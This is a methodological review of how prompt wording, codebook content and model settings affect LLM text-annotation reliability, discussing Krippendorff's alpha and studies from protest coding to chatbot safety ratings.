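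A shift in probability changes the label only if it makes a different answer the most likely one. In a separate test with one wording of the investor prompt, GPT-4o gave the first business a probability of 0.68 to 0.92 over 100 runs. From 0.80, a fall of 16.5 percentage points would leave the first business well ahead, while a fall of 28 points would bring it down to 0.52, barely above half.

The mechanism is easier to see with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally likely. Every word in a prompt enters the model's calculation, so a new wording usually moves the log-odds a little. The table shows what happens at temperature 0 if it lowers them by 0.5 for every text:

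| Probability of "yes", original wording | Log-odds | Log-odds after rewording | New probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.44 | 0.92 | Still yes |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Still yes |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.48 | Changes to no |
| 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.40 | Changes to no |
| 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.91 | 0.29 | Still no |

Only texts with an original probability between 0.50 and 0.62 get a new label. The same rewording could therefore change almost no labels in a sample of clear cases but a large share in a sample of borderline ones. The changes all go in the same direction, so they do not cancel out when a researcher estimates how common a frame is.

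Real shifts are less uniform, but in experiments with other small changes, answers near the boundary were also the most likely to change. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports on models that answer questions about images. Adding irrelevant text to the question changed the difference between the two answers roughly linearly, and answers with the smallest initial difference were the most likely to flip. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) altered French test questions. In all six models, correct answers most often became wrong when the model's top two choices had been nearly tied.

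Such flips can occur even when the prompt doesn't change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 pick the better of two answers to each of 500 questions and then ran the same prompt again at temperature 0. The outcome changed for 21% of the questions, including 43% of those that a separate run had scored as a tie and about 5% of those with a clear winner. The overall score for each of the two competing models moved by only about one point out of 100.

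### Separating rewording from a second run

If a fifth of labels can change without any rewording, a test of wording needs a baseline. Bellibatlu and colleagues had each model judge every item four times, twice with each of two wordings. They measured the effect of rewording as the drop in agreement from repeated runs of the same wording to runs with different wordings. If a model gives the same label on 98% of items with a repeated prompt and on 90% when the wording changes, rewording lowers agreement by eight percentage points. Agreement fell on all four of their tasks, but on only two did the drop pass the threshold they had set for a meaningful effect. Within a family of models, larger ones were not reliably more stable.

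Subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs can also hide an effect of wording. If a model already changes many of its borderline labels from run to run, there are fewer stable labels for a new wording to change, and the difference looks small. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results from models whose repeated-run agreement is below 90%.

The baseline turned out to matter for one of the most recent models. In November 2026, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The models decided whether texts met a written definition of a concept such as protest or terrorism, and could answer "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". For seven of the definitions, the researchers wrote two paraphrases that kept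 every requirement. The table shows the average share of texts on which two wordings led to different labels:

| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 5.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Assassination | 11.7% | 15.2% | 12.1% |
| Terrorism | 13.8% | 10.9% | 13.9% |
| Hate speech | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Climate contrarianism | 7.6% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Fake news | 9.7% | 4.9% | 22.2% |

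Mamaev and colleagues also reran a few batches with Claude Sonnet 5 and an unchanged prompt. On protest, 5.0% of the labels changed, fewer than with a paraphrase, so rewording seems to have had some effect. On assassination, 12.2% changed, as many as with a paraphrase. Both figures are rough because the reruns covered only 182 labels. Gemma and Qwen ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and a rerun on a second platform reproduced about 99% of their labels on the other four concepts. For those two models, nearly all the differences in the table come from the wording.

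The 22.2% for fake news is an artefact of batching. The researchers sent texts to Claude Sonnet 5 in batches of up to 50, and the model gave nearly every text in a batch the same label. With the original wording, it labelled four of the 12 batches "indeterminate" and the other eight "exclude". With both paraphrases, it labelled everything "exclude". The original therefore differed from each paraphrase on a third of the texts, while the paraphrases matched each other, so the average difference across the three pairs of prompts was 22.2%. When the researchers resubmitted one of the four "indeterminate" batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude".

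These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. For one definition of protest, Gemma included about 30% of the texts, and labels differed between wordings on 6.2%. This corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.85 to 0.91, depending on how the remaining labels were divided between "exclude" and "indeterminate". Labels for hate speech differed less often, but the models included at most 3.3% of those texts, and when inclusion is that rare, even a small difference lowers alpha considerably. If a model includes 2% of texts and excludes the rest, labels that differ between wordings on 1.6% of texts give an alpha of 0.59.

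The sample also affects the comparison between concepts. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately selected borderline cases of protest and assassination, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism. They drew the other texts at random. More labels should change among the deliberately selected texts, for the reason shown in the log-odds table.

The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which labels work tasks by their exposure to automation, also tested three paraphrases of its labelling prompt, written by GPT-5.4. With each paraphrase, between 84.3% and 88.7% of 1,000 tasks kept their original label of "exposed" or "not exposed". If half of the tasks were exposed, alpha between the original and each paraphrase would be about 0.69 to 0.77. That is much higher than the average of 0.43 that Reiss found with GPT-3.5, but below 0.80. The sample contained equal numbers of tasks from each level of exposure,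 so borderline tasks may have been more common than in the full dataset.

### Whether people also react to rewording

Rewording the instructions might also change human coders' labels. Subasic and colleagues gave the five wordings of their grading prompts to ten freelancers, who judged 650 items, with at least three people judging each one. Agreement was 0.80 by Fleiss' kappa and 0.63 by Krippendorff's alpha.

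Even the lower figure is well above the models' average kappa of 0.40, although the comparison puts the people at a disadvantage. Their disagreements reflect differences between individuals as well as changes in wording, while each model is compared only with itself. When the wording stayed the same, the models' repeated runs had a kappa of 0.89.

The human figures are puzzling, however, because Fleiss' kappa and alpha should be almost equal for unordered labels. The paper also rescaled all its human measures to run from 0 to 1. If it did so by converting from the usual scale of −1 to 1, an alpha of 0.63 would be 0.26 on the usual scale. The paper cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement among people from 0.81 to 0.72. That drop is easier to interpret, and it suggests that people are sensitive to wording too, though much less than the models in this experiment.

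### Voting across prompts

A researcher can run several wordings of a prompt and use the most common label instead of searching for the best wording. Liu tested this on the question types by comparing the results of different groups of prompts. For GPT-4o mini, agreement was about 0.71 between single prompts, nearly 0.9 between groups of five and 0.95 between groups of ten. Accuracy also rose by about 9% with ten prompts. Some of the gain in agreement may come from overlap between the groups, since there were only 20 prompts and two different groups of ten share at least one unless they divide the 20 exactly between them.

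Voting over repeated runs of one prompt is less useful for reducing the effect of wording. In Reiss's experiment, it raised agreement between the two temperatures from 0.75 to 0.91 because it removed random variation. But alpha between "classify" and "rate" stayed at or below 0.6 because each vote still depended on a single wording.

How much a vote across wordings helps depends on how close a text is to the boundary. Suppose a researcher picks wordings at random from a large set of equivalent prompts. The table shows how often the vote would come out in favour of the less common label:

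| Share of all wordings that give the less common label | 1 prompt | 3 prompts | 5 prompts | 9 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |

Three prompts are enough to settle most texts on which differently worded prompts usually agree. When the prompts split almost evenly on a text, even nine prompts would often give a different result from another nine. The split is still useful because it identifies texts that a person should read.

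In the grading tasks with more than two labels, Subasic and colleagues found that more than half of the five wordings gave the same label for only 59% of items. They compared several ways of combining the five results on three datasets for which human ratings were available. The figures are correlations with those ratings:

| Dataset | Original prompt | Most common label | Average | Majority label, undecided items dropped |
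|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The most common label did better than the original prompt on one dataset and worse on the other two. Averaging helped on all three, but it is only possible when the labels form a scale. The last column has the highest correlations partly because it leaves out the items on which the wordings disagreed, which are probably harder for people too. A researcher who needs a label for every text can't drop those items. The experiment did not compare these results with five runs of a single prompt, so some of the improvement may come from repetition rather than from varied wording.

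If the model makes the same mistake with every wording, voting cannot correct it and only makes the wrong label look more stable. Liu found a possible case of this in the fact-checks, where only about 30% of the ratings were exactly right and accuracy hardly changed from prompt to prompt.

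## Experiments that change what the prompt tells the model

A researcher can also change what a prompt tells the model, for example by adding a definition, a rule for hard cases or a worked example. If the labels change, the model may simply be following its new instructions. These experiments show which additions bring a model's labels closer to people's, but it is harder to tell whether the closer labels are also better measurements.

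### Human codebooks as prompts

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts and sent about 703,000 requests to four models. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, and two versions of Qwen 3.5 that anyone can download, one with 397 billion parameters and one with 9 billion.

Coders used one codebook to decide whether a player in a group experiment had made a promise or was engaging in empty talk, and the other two to judge how many steps ahead a player was thinking. A level-0 player ignores what others might do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on. The messages they coded came from a voting game and a set of coordination games, in which players try to match each other's choices.

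Çelebi and Penczynski separated each codebook into rules for the categories, a description of the game, the theory behind the levels (for the two strategic-thinking tasks) and worked examples, and varied each part independently. The rules appeared either in full or as a single sentence. The game and the theory appeared in full, at about half length, at about a quarter, or not at all. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 gave the same label as the people:

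| Prompt | Promises | Strategic thinking, voting game | Strategic thinking, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line rules only | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Full codebook without examples | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| One-line rules and examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Full codebook with examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

The full codebook added more than 30 percentage points on both strategic-thinking tasks and almost nothing on promises. Çelebi and Penczynski's explanation is that promises appear throughout a model's training data, whereas levels of strategic thinking are a technical idea that the model has to learn from the prompt. The category names may also matter, because "promise" is meaningful without a definition and "2" is not.

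Knowing the word "promise" was not enough, however, since the 21 worked examples raised accuracy to almost 90% even with one-line rules. The examples presumably showed how the human coders distinguished a promise from a vague expression of goodwill, which the written rules apparently did not. The codebook for the coordination games had only five examples, and adding the full text to them still gained about 12 points.

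The parts of a codebook can partly replace one another. When the prompt gave one-line rules for the voting game, adding the theory alone helped a great deal, but adding the description of the game helped little or did harm unless the prompt also included the theory. When the prompt contained the full rules, neither addition made much difference to the two large models. The small models did best with full rules and little or no background.

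Only GPT-5.4's results match the 82–88% agreement with people that Çelebi and Penczynski give as their summary for all four models. With the full codebook and examples, the smallest Qwen model reached 79% agreement on promises, 83% on the voting game and 68% on the coordination games.

Letting the model reason before answering was no substitute for the codebook. On the voting game, reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy with one-line rules from 47% to 36%. On promises, it raised accuracy with one-line rules from 73% to 83%, but when the reasoning model had the human coders' full codebook, its agreement with them fell back to 73%. With the full codebook, reasoning made no significant difference on any task.

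### Format and framing

Çelebi and Penczynski also changed how the prompts presented their content. They compared headings and bullet lists with four plainer layouts, and tested two kinds of opening sentence. One described the task and named the type of game, and the other gave the model a role, such as a behavioural economist. The table counts the comparisons in which accuracy changed significantly in either direction:

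| Model | Format, one-line rules | Framing, one-line rules | Format, full codebook | Framing, full codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 9 |

With one-line rules, 30 of the 84 comparisons showed a significant effect. The smallest model was the most sensitive to format. The effects had no consistent direction. Framing mostly helped the small Qwen model but mostly hurt the large one. With the full codebook, only six of the 84 comparisons were significant.

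Four of those six were for GPT-5.4, although Çelebi and Penczynski write that surface changes had no significant effect on this model. GPT-5.4's three framing effects were all gains of about 3 to 4 points, and all involved the sentence that named the game. That sentence arguably counts as content rather than a surface change, but the full codebook already described the game, so it is not clear why repeating it helped. Giving the model a role had no significant effect by itself on any model that had the full codebook.

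Other changes to the full codebook also had little effect. Çelebi and Penczynski translated the prompts into Turkish or German and back into English, which changed accuracy by less than one point for all four models when the prompt contained no examples. GPT-5.4 did about as well with the original codebooks, including their payment instructions and software notes, as with the cleaned versions. Padding the prompts with irrelevant text did not affect GPT-5.4 either. These changes sometimes affected the smaller models.

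### Do thin prompts explain unstable labels?

Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that labels which change with the wording probably result from prompts that give too little information or from small models. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, reach a similar conclusion about very short prompts. Their most minimal prompts contained only the text followed by a cue such as "Sentiment:". Prompts of about 25 words, with an instruction and a list of labels, gave higher accuracy and less variation. Adding examples removed most of the remaining sensitivity caused by underspecified prompts.

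The explanation fits some of the earlier results on rewording, such as Reiss's experiment, which used GPT-3.5 and in which nine of the ten instructions were short. But Çelebi and Penczynski's own evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured accuracy, which stays the same when a change of prompt introduces as many errors as it corrects.

Their significance test has the same limitation, since it checks only whether the changes favour one prompt. Suppose a new format changed whether GPT-5.4 was right on 50 of the 493 messages from the voting game. At their threshold of p < 0.001, at least 37 of those 50 changes would have to favour the same prompt to count as an effect. A split of 30 to 20 would appear in the table as no effect, although a tenth of the labels had changed.

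They also kept only texts that two people had labeled the same way. On promises, the two coders' alpha was just 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements. If promises and empty talk were about equally common, the coders disagreed on roughly a quarter of the statements. Leaving out the disputed texts gives cleaner reference labels, but it removes the texts whose model labels are most likely to change when the model's probabilities shift slightly.

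The only alphas that Çelebi and Penczynski report for models measure agreement between successive versions of GPT given the same prompt. These alphas were 0.89 to 0.91 on promises and 0.84 to 0.88 on the voting game. Çelebi and Penczynski compare the promise figures with the human coders' 0.48, but the models probably coded an easier sample that left out the disputed statements.

The results of Mamaev and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the thin-prompt explanation. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 full written definitions, yet paraphrasing the definition of protest changed 12% of the model's labels. A second run with the original wording would have changed only some of those labels. Their deliberately borderline texts may be the main reason their results differ, because a longer codebook does not make every text clear. Çelebi and Penczynski call experimental economics a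 best case because its codebooks rest on formal models and its players write short messages about a game with fixed rules. They expect tweets and parliamentary speeches to be harder.

They also suggest testing a prompt by rewording it. If the results don't change, the prompt probably contains all the information that the model can use. But their promise task is a counterexample. Paraphrasing the full codebook barely changed accuracy, yet adding examples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14 points.

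### Privacy, incivility and news

Studies with other kinds of text also find that more detailed prompts tend to help, but by very different amounts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes, 2025), 13 models rated how private 250 texts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The texts included emails, tweets, reviews and posts about mental health. A simple prompt described only the two ends of the scale and allowed decimals. An improved prompt described all five points, required a whole number and asked for a reason before the rating. Alpha across the 13 models rose from 0.54 with the simple prompt to 0.58 with the improved one.

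The improved prompt changed several things, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The choice of model affected alpha far more than the prompt did. Alpha was 0.84 among the commercial models, 0.37 among the open ones, and only 0.13 between the two smallest. Each rating was the average of five runs, rounded to a whole number, which removes some random variation.

Meisenbacher and colleagues gave the improved prompt's scale to 677 people, whose alpha was 0.39. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, but they rated privacy higher, tending towards 3 and 4 while people most often chose 1 or 2. The study compared the models with people only on the improved prompt, so the rise in the models' alpha from 0.54 to 0.58 does not show that they moved closer to human judgement.

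Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, in *Collaborative human-AI risk annotation*, found a much larger effect. They built a tool in which a person and GPT-3.5 code online comments together, and tested four prompts for deciding whether a comment was civil. Each prompt added something to the one before it:

| Prompt | Percentage agreement with a person | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence instruction | 66% | 0.26 |
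| With definition and six types of incivility | 72% | 0.48 |
| With an example of each type | 78% | 0.54 |
| With step-by-step reasoning and a corrective conversation | 86% | 0.71 |
| Two people, in an earlier study | 88% | 0.76 |

The test used only 50 comments, so adding the definition produced just three more agreements. If the model had kept using the two labels at the same rates, those three agreements would have raised kappa to about 0.39, but it rose to 0.48. The definition must therefore also have changed how often the model called comments uncivil. For the last prompt, the 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.5 to 0.9, which is too wide to show whether the model had matched the two people.

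The last prompt included a conversation in which a researcher pointed out an insult that the model had missed because it was only implied. The codebook already said that insults could be implicit, but the model began to recognise implicit insults only after this conversation. The two human coders had also trained together several times before their test, so the comparison is fairer than one between trained coders and a model given only the codebook.

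*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding definitions to a prompt can help one model and harm another. The study used 362,928 labels from three older models, with up to 16 prompts for each of four tasks. Definitions raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 53% to 68% on the framing of news headlines and from 69% to 73% on toxic comments, but made no difference when it judged whether a tweet supported a rumour. For Falcon-7B, a small model, definitions lowered accuracy on toxic comments from 31% to 24%.

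With the definitions in the prompt, Google's PaLM 2 gave a valid label to fewer than 1% of the headlines, compared with 40% without them. Its measured accuracy on headlines rose from 62% to 76%, but the 76% covers only the few headlines that received valid labels. Alpha calculated from the valid labels alone would be just as misleading.

Asking for an explanation had one of the largest effects, although the request adds no information about the categories. ChatGPT labelled 20% of film reviews neutral without the request and 54% with it, while people labelled 18% neutral. A study of public opinion could reach quite different conclusions depending on whether its prompt asked for an explanation.

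One result seems to contradict the advice to use a human codebook as the prompt. In *ChatGPT’s Potential for Quantitative Content Analysis*, Hohenwalde, Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues had three GPT models find the people mentioned in German news articles and assign each one to science, politics, advocacy or another group. With the original codebook, F1 was between 0.26 and 0.38. A shorter prompt with keywords and examples raised it only slightly, to between 0.36 and 0.42. When a separate program found the names first, F1 rose to between 0.70 and 0.82.

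The low scores seem to come mostly from errors in finding the names. With the shorter prompt, GPT-3.5 assigned 268 of the 302 people in the published table of matches (89%) to the right group. When the other program supplied the names, it assigned 364 of 421 (86%) correctly. Splitting the task helped the model code the right units but did not improve the classification.

### Adding a party name

Information in the text can also change how a model labels it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an earlier experiment on human coders with language models, using 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Four models from OpenAI and Meta labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. They did this five times per statement, once without a party name and once with each of four party names inserted, as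 in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

Naming the Greens made a positive label 13.9 percentage points more likely than naming no party, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made a negative label 17.2 points more likely. Naming the centre-left and centre-right parties had smaller effects in the expected directions. In the original experiment, people reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

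Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect language models more than people. Under the statistical model used for the human data, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 46 percentage points for language models and 22 for people. The 46-point estimate is much larger than 13.9 points because it accounts for differences between statements and describes a typical one. The 13.9-point figure is closer to an average over all statements, including those clear enough to keep their label.

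Alpha across ten repeated runs was mostly above 0.8, and close to 1 for Meta's models, whichever party the statement named, so it did not reveal the effect of the party name. In some cases, the party name did change agreement with human coders. For GPT-4o, alpha with the human coders was 0.68 when statements carried the centre-left party's name and 0.37 when they carried the Freedom Party's.

Whether this is bias depends on the concept being coded. The party name should make no difference if the concept is what the sentence itself expresses, but it is legitimate evidence if the concept is the party's position, because "objective immigration policy" may well mean something different from the Freedom Party than from the Greens. Two teams coding different concepts could therefore get different labels from the same model, and both could be correct.

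### Whether the model uses the codebook

A model may rely on a category's name even when the prompt defines the category. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, illustrate this with two projects that code protests. One counts rallies in support of a person or policy, and the other excludes them. A model that relied on the word "protest" would give the same labels with either codebook. Alpha between the two sets of labels would be 1, but at least one set would be wrong.

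Halterman and Keith tested whether models follow a codebook's rules by adding a note that a category did not apply if the document mentioned an elephant. They then added a sentence about elephants to some documents. To pass, a model had to drop the label when both the note and the sentence were present, and keep it otherwise. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, did poorly. They also became less accurate when Halterman and Keith replaced the category names with meaningless ones or attached each name to a different definition.

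Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used such swaps on a larger scale. If the entry for "rally" now contains the definition of a march, a model that follows the codebook should label a march "rally". The table shows what Mistral 7B did with 1,000 documents from each of three datasets, averaged over ten different swaps:

| Dataset | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another valid label |
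|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |

The test is artificial, since a person told that a march is called a "rally" might suspect a misprint. It also differs from the usual problem, in which a project draws the boundary of a familiar category slightly differently. The models are also much smaller than GPT-5.4. Nakamura and colleagues found that sufficiently capable models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other when both used detailed codebooks.

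When Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and a Llama model on human-labelled examples, the models became more accurate with the normal codebook. On all three datasets in the swap test, however, the trained models kept the original label more often, by 5 to 29 points, and did not reliably follow the new definitions any more often than before. The training had taught them to reproduce the existing labels rather than to apply the rules.

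Examples in the prompt can work in the same way. Mishra and colleagues had a program find the labelled texts most similar to each new one and add them to the prompt. This improved the labels considerably on two datasets, but giving each new text the most common label among those similar texts, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement.

### When higher agreement is not better measurement

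A content change can raise alpha by making the codebook clearer or by replacing the concept with one that is easier to code. Suppose two people code 100 climate speeches. Each finds the security frame in 30, and they disagree about 16, all concerning floods or drought. Alpha is 0.62. The researcher adds a rule that only talk of armed conflict counts. Each person now finds the frame in 15 speeches and they disagree about two, so alpha is 0.92. If the study was about how politicians present floods and drought as threats, the new labels are more reliable but miss much of what the study was meant to measure.

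*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) separates errors in applying a definition from errors caused by an incomplete definition. A more accurate model makes fewer errors of the first kind, but it cannot remove the bias from an incomplete definition, because it applies that definition more consistently.

Agreement with human labels can also rise because the model has picked up coding habits that are not in the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook for deciding whether politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders apparently relied in part on criteria that came from their discussions and were not written in the codebook.

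Worked examples can pass on some of those unwritten conventions, which may be why they helped so much with promises. That is useful if the researcher trusts the original coders and wants more labels like theirs, but less so if the aim is to apply the written definition, because the examples may also pass on the coders' mistakes.

Tai and Li therefore recommend reading five to ten of the affected documents before changing a codebook. If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model made the error. If it clearly supports the model's label, the researcher should recheck the human label. If the rule is unclear but the existing definition settles the case, the researcher can clarify the wording and test the new version on other documents. If the definition does not settle the case, a new rule would change the concept, and the researcher has to decide whether the changed concept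 is still the one the study is about.

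## Reports from single coding projects

Most researchers who code texts with a model use one prompt without testing others. They have people label a sample of the texts and report how well the model's labels match the human ones. Such a report can show whether the model was usable for that task, but not how much the prompt's wording mattered.

Two of the six projects described here concern chatbots and mental health. Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians and models rate how safely chatbots responded to users at risk of suicide (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026), and Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues studied chatbot responses to users with delusions (*Lost in Delusion*, 2026). Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues coded what refugees said they needed (*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, 2026). Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues looked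 for evaluative language in TED talks (*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, 2026). Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues rated summaries of a workplace survey (*Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, 2025), and Keith, Pavlik and colleagues checked student essays for concepts from criminology (*Comparing Zero-Shot Large Language Model Prompting with Human Coding of Theory Concepts*).

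| Task | Units | Human standard for the model | Human–human alpha | Human–model alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees' main need | 150 transcripts | Two coders, with a lead researcher settling disputes | 0.94 | 0.17 to 0.92 |
| Safety with suicidal users | 90 conversations | Majority of three clinicians | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Safety with deluded users | 180 replies | Five trained annotators | 0.83 (average) | 0.76 (average) |
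| Empathy in the same replies | 180 replies | The same annotators | 0.39 (average) | 0.39 (average) |
| Whether a sentence is evaluative | 440 sentences | One senior researcher | 0.38 (students) | 0.30 to 0.35 |
| Coherence of summaries | 70 summaries | Human raters, number not given | Not reported | 0.49 to 0.60 |
| Concepts in student essays | 67 essays | Two pairs of coders, by consensus | Not recorded | Correlations of 0.56 to 0.75 instead |

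The last column does not rank the models or the tasks, because the projects set the human standard in different ways.

### Safety and empathy in chatbot replies

Aquilina and colleagues simulated conversations in which users became increasingly distressed. Some of these users also held a delusion, such as the belief that a chatbot is a god. The annotators used the same rubric as the model, a version of Qwen3. Of the 180 replies, 158 had scores from at least two annotators.

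| Label | Human–human alpha | Human–model alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Directs the user to help | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Enables harm | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Confirms the delusion | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Validates emotions | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Encourages the user to elaborate | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Anyone can check whether a reply tells the user to see a professional, but judging whether it dismisses the user's emotions depends on how the reader imagines the user's reaction. On the four empathy labels, the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. However, no label had an alpha near 0.667, so the model's ratings were still not reliable. Aquilina and colleagues treat the empathy ratings as secondary.

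Dismissive replies may also have been rare, which would lower alpha. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement alongside alpha because some safety labels are almost always "no".

### Consensus labels as the reference

In the suicide-risk project, six clinicians rated chatbot conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They rated five aspects, including whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The model's prompt contained the same questions and instructions as the clinicians' rating form. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the model and the majority rating.

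This does not mean that the model was more consistent than a clinician, because a majority of three is less noisy than one person's rating and therefore easier to agree with. Of the 450 cases (90 conversations with five aspects each), all three clinicians gave the same rating in 336, exactly two agreed in 113, and all three differed in one. The average clinician therefore matched the consensus about 91% of the time, which corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.88. That figure is inflated because the clinicians' own ratings helped to form the consensus.

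The treatment of irrelevant cases also affects alpha. Bentley and colleagues counted "not relevant" as a rating. A rater who chose it for the first aspect automatically gave it for the other four, so a single agreement could count five times. They therefore also calculated alpha without these automatic ratings. For two of their safety labels, Aquilina and colleagues left out every reply to which no annotator thought the label applied. The two projects' safety alphas would not be comparable even if the texts were the same.

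The humanitarian benchmark raises the same problem of comparing a model with a consensus. It comes from KoboToolbox, a data collection platform for aid organisations that offers AI-assisted coding. Two experienced coders assigned each of 150 transcripts to one of nine categories, such as food, physical safety or inclusivity, which covers discrimination. A lead researcher settled their eight disagreements. In April 2026, the researchers ran 46 configurations of 20 models with one prompt that contained the codebook. Each configuration coded every transcript seven times, and the researchers kept the most common label.

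Thirty-two configurations reached an alpha of at least 0.80, and the best, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.92. Marston and colleagues conclude that several models were about as reliable as experienced human coders, whose alpha was 0.94. But the 0.94 measures the two coders' agreement with each other, not with the final reference. If the lead researcher settled each disagreement by siding with one of them, the average coder matched the reference on 146 transcripts, for an alpha of about 0.97, compared with about 140 transcripts for the best model.

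The models' reasoning settings had a large effect on alpha, even with the same prompt. Turning on reasoning raised alpha from 0.65 to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.61 to 0.82 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But for GPT-5.4, alpha fell from 0.90 at the low reasoning setting to 0.84 at the highest. To repeat the coding, a second team would therefore need the paper to report these settings as well as the model.

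Alpha also did not reflect invalid answers. With high reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini matched the reference in 82% of its runs and gave no usable code in 7%. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning matched it in 89% and always gave a usable code. Yet o4-mini had the higher alpha (0.89 against 0.87), probably because the calculation treated invalid codes as missing.

A high alpha also hid errors that would matter to an aid organisation. GPT-oss-120B had an alpha of 0.88 but was weak at recognising discrimination. When a refugee described being refused a service because of who they were, models with this weakness tended to code the service, such as medical treatment, instead of the discrimination. An organisation relying on those codes might send more medicine to a clinic that was turning people away. Only 19 transcripts tested this ability, so errors on them had little effect on the overall alpha.

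It is not clear how well these results carry over to real interviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcripts from outlines that specified which needs to mention. The researchers made many of the transcripts indirect or rambling, but people in a camp may be harder to understand in ways that the outlines did not cover. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the models tested. Its best alpha was 0.85, lower than that of several models from other companies, so writing the transcripts gave it no obvious advantage.

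### One expert as the reference

Imamovic and colleagues had 24 linguistics students code the sentences of 22 TED talks, with two students per talk. The students first decided whether a sentence was evaluative. If it was, they chose among affect (the speaker's feelings), judgement (of people's character or behaviour) and appreciation (of things), and could choose more than one. A senior researcher coded 440 of the sentences, and those labels served as the reference for three models. The table shows alphas averaged over the talks' 11 subject areas, and its last three columns compare each model with the senior researcher:

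| Label | Students only | Students with the senior researcher | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative or not | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Affect | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Judgement | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Appreciation | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

On the three categories, every model agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did. On whether a sentence was evaluative, the models look about equal to the students, but the students' 0.30 is a pooled alpha for all three people, so it includes the students' agreement with each other (0.38). If pooled alpha is roughly the average over the three pairs, the students' alpha with the senior researcher was about 0.26, below all three models. This estimate is rough because the 0.38 and the 0.30 may not cover the same sentences.

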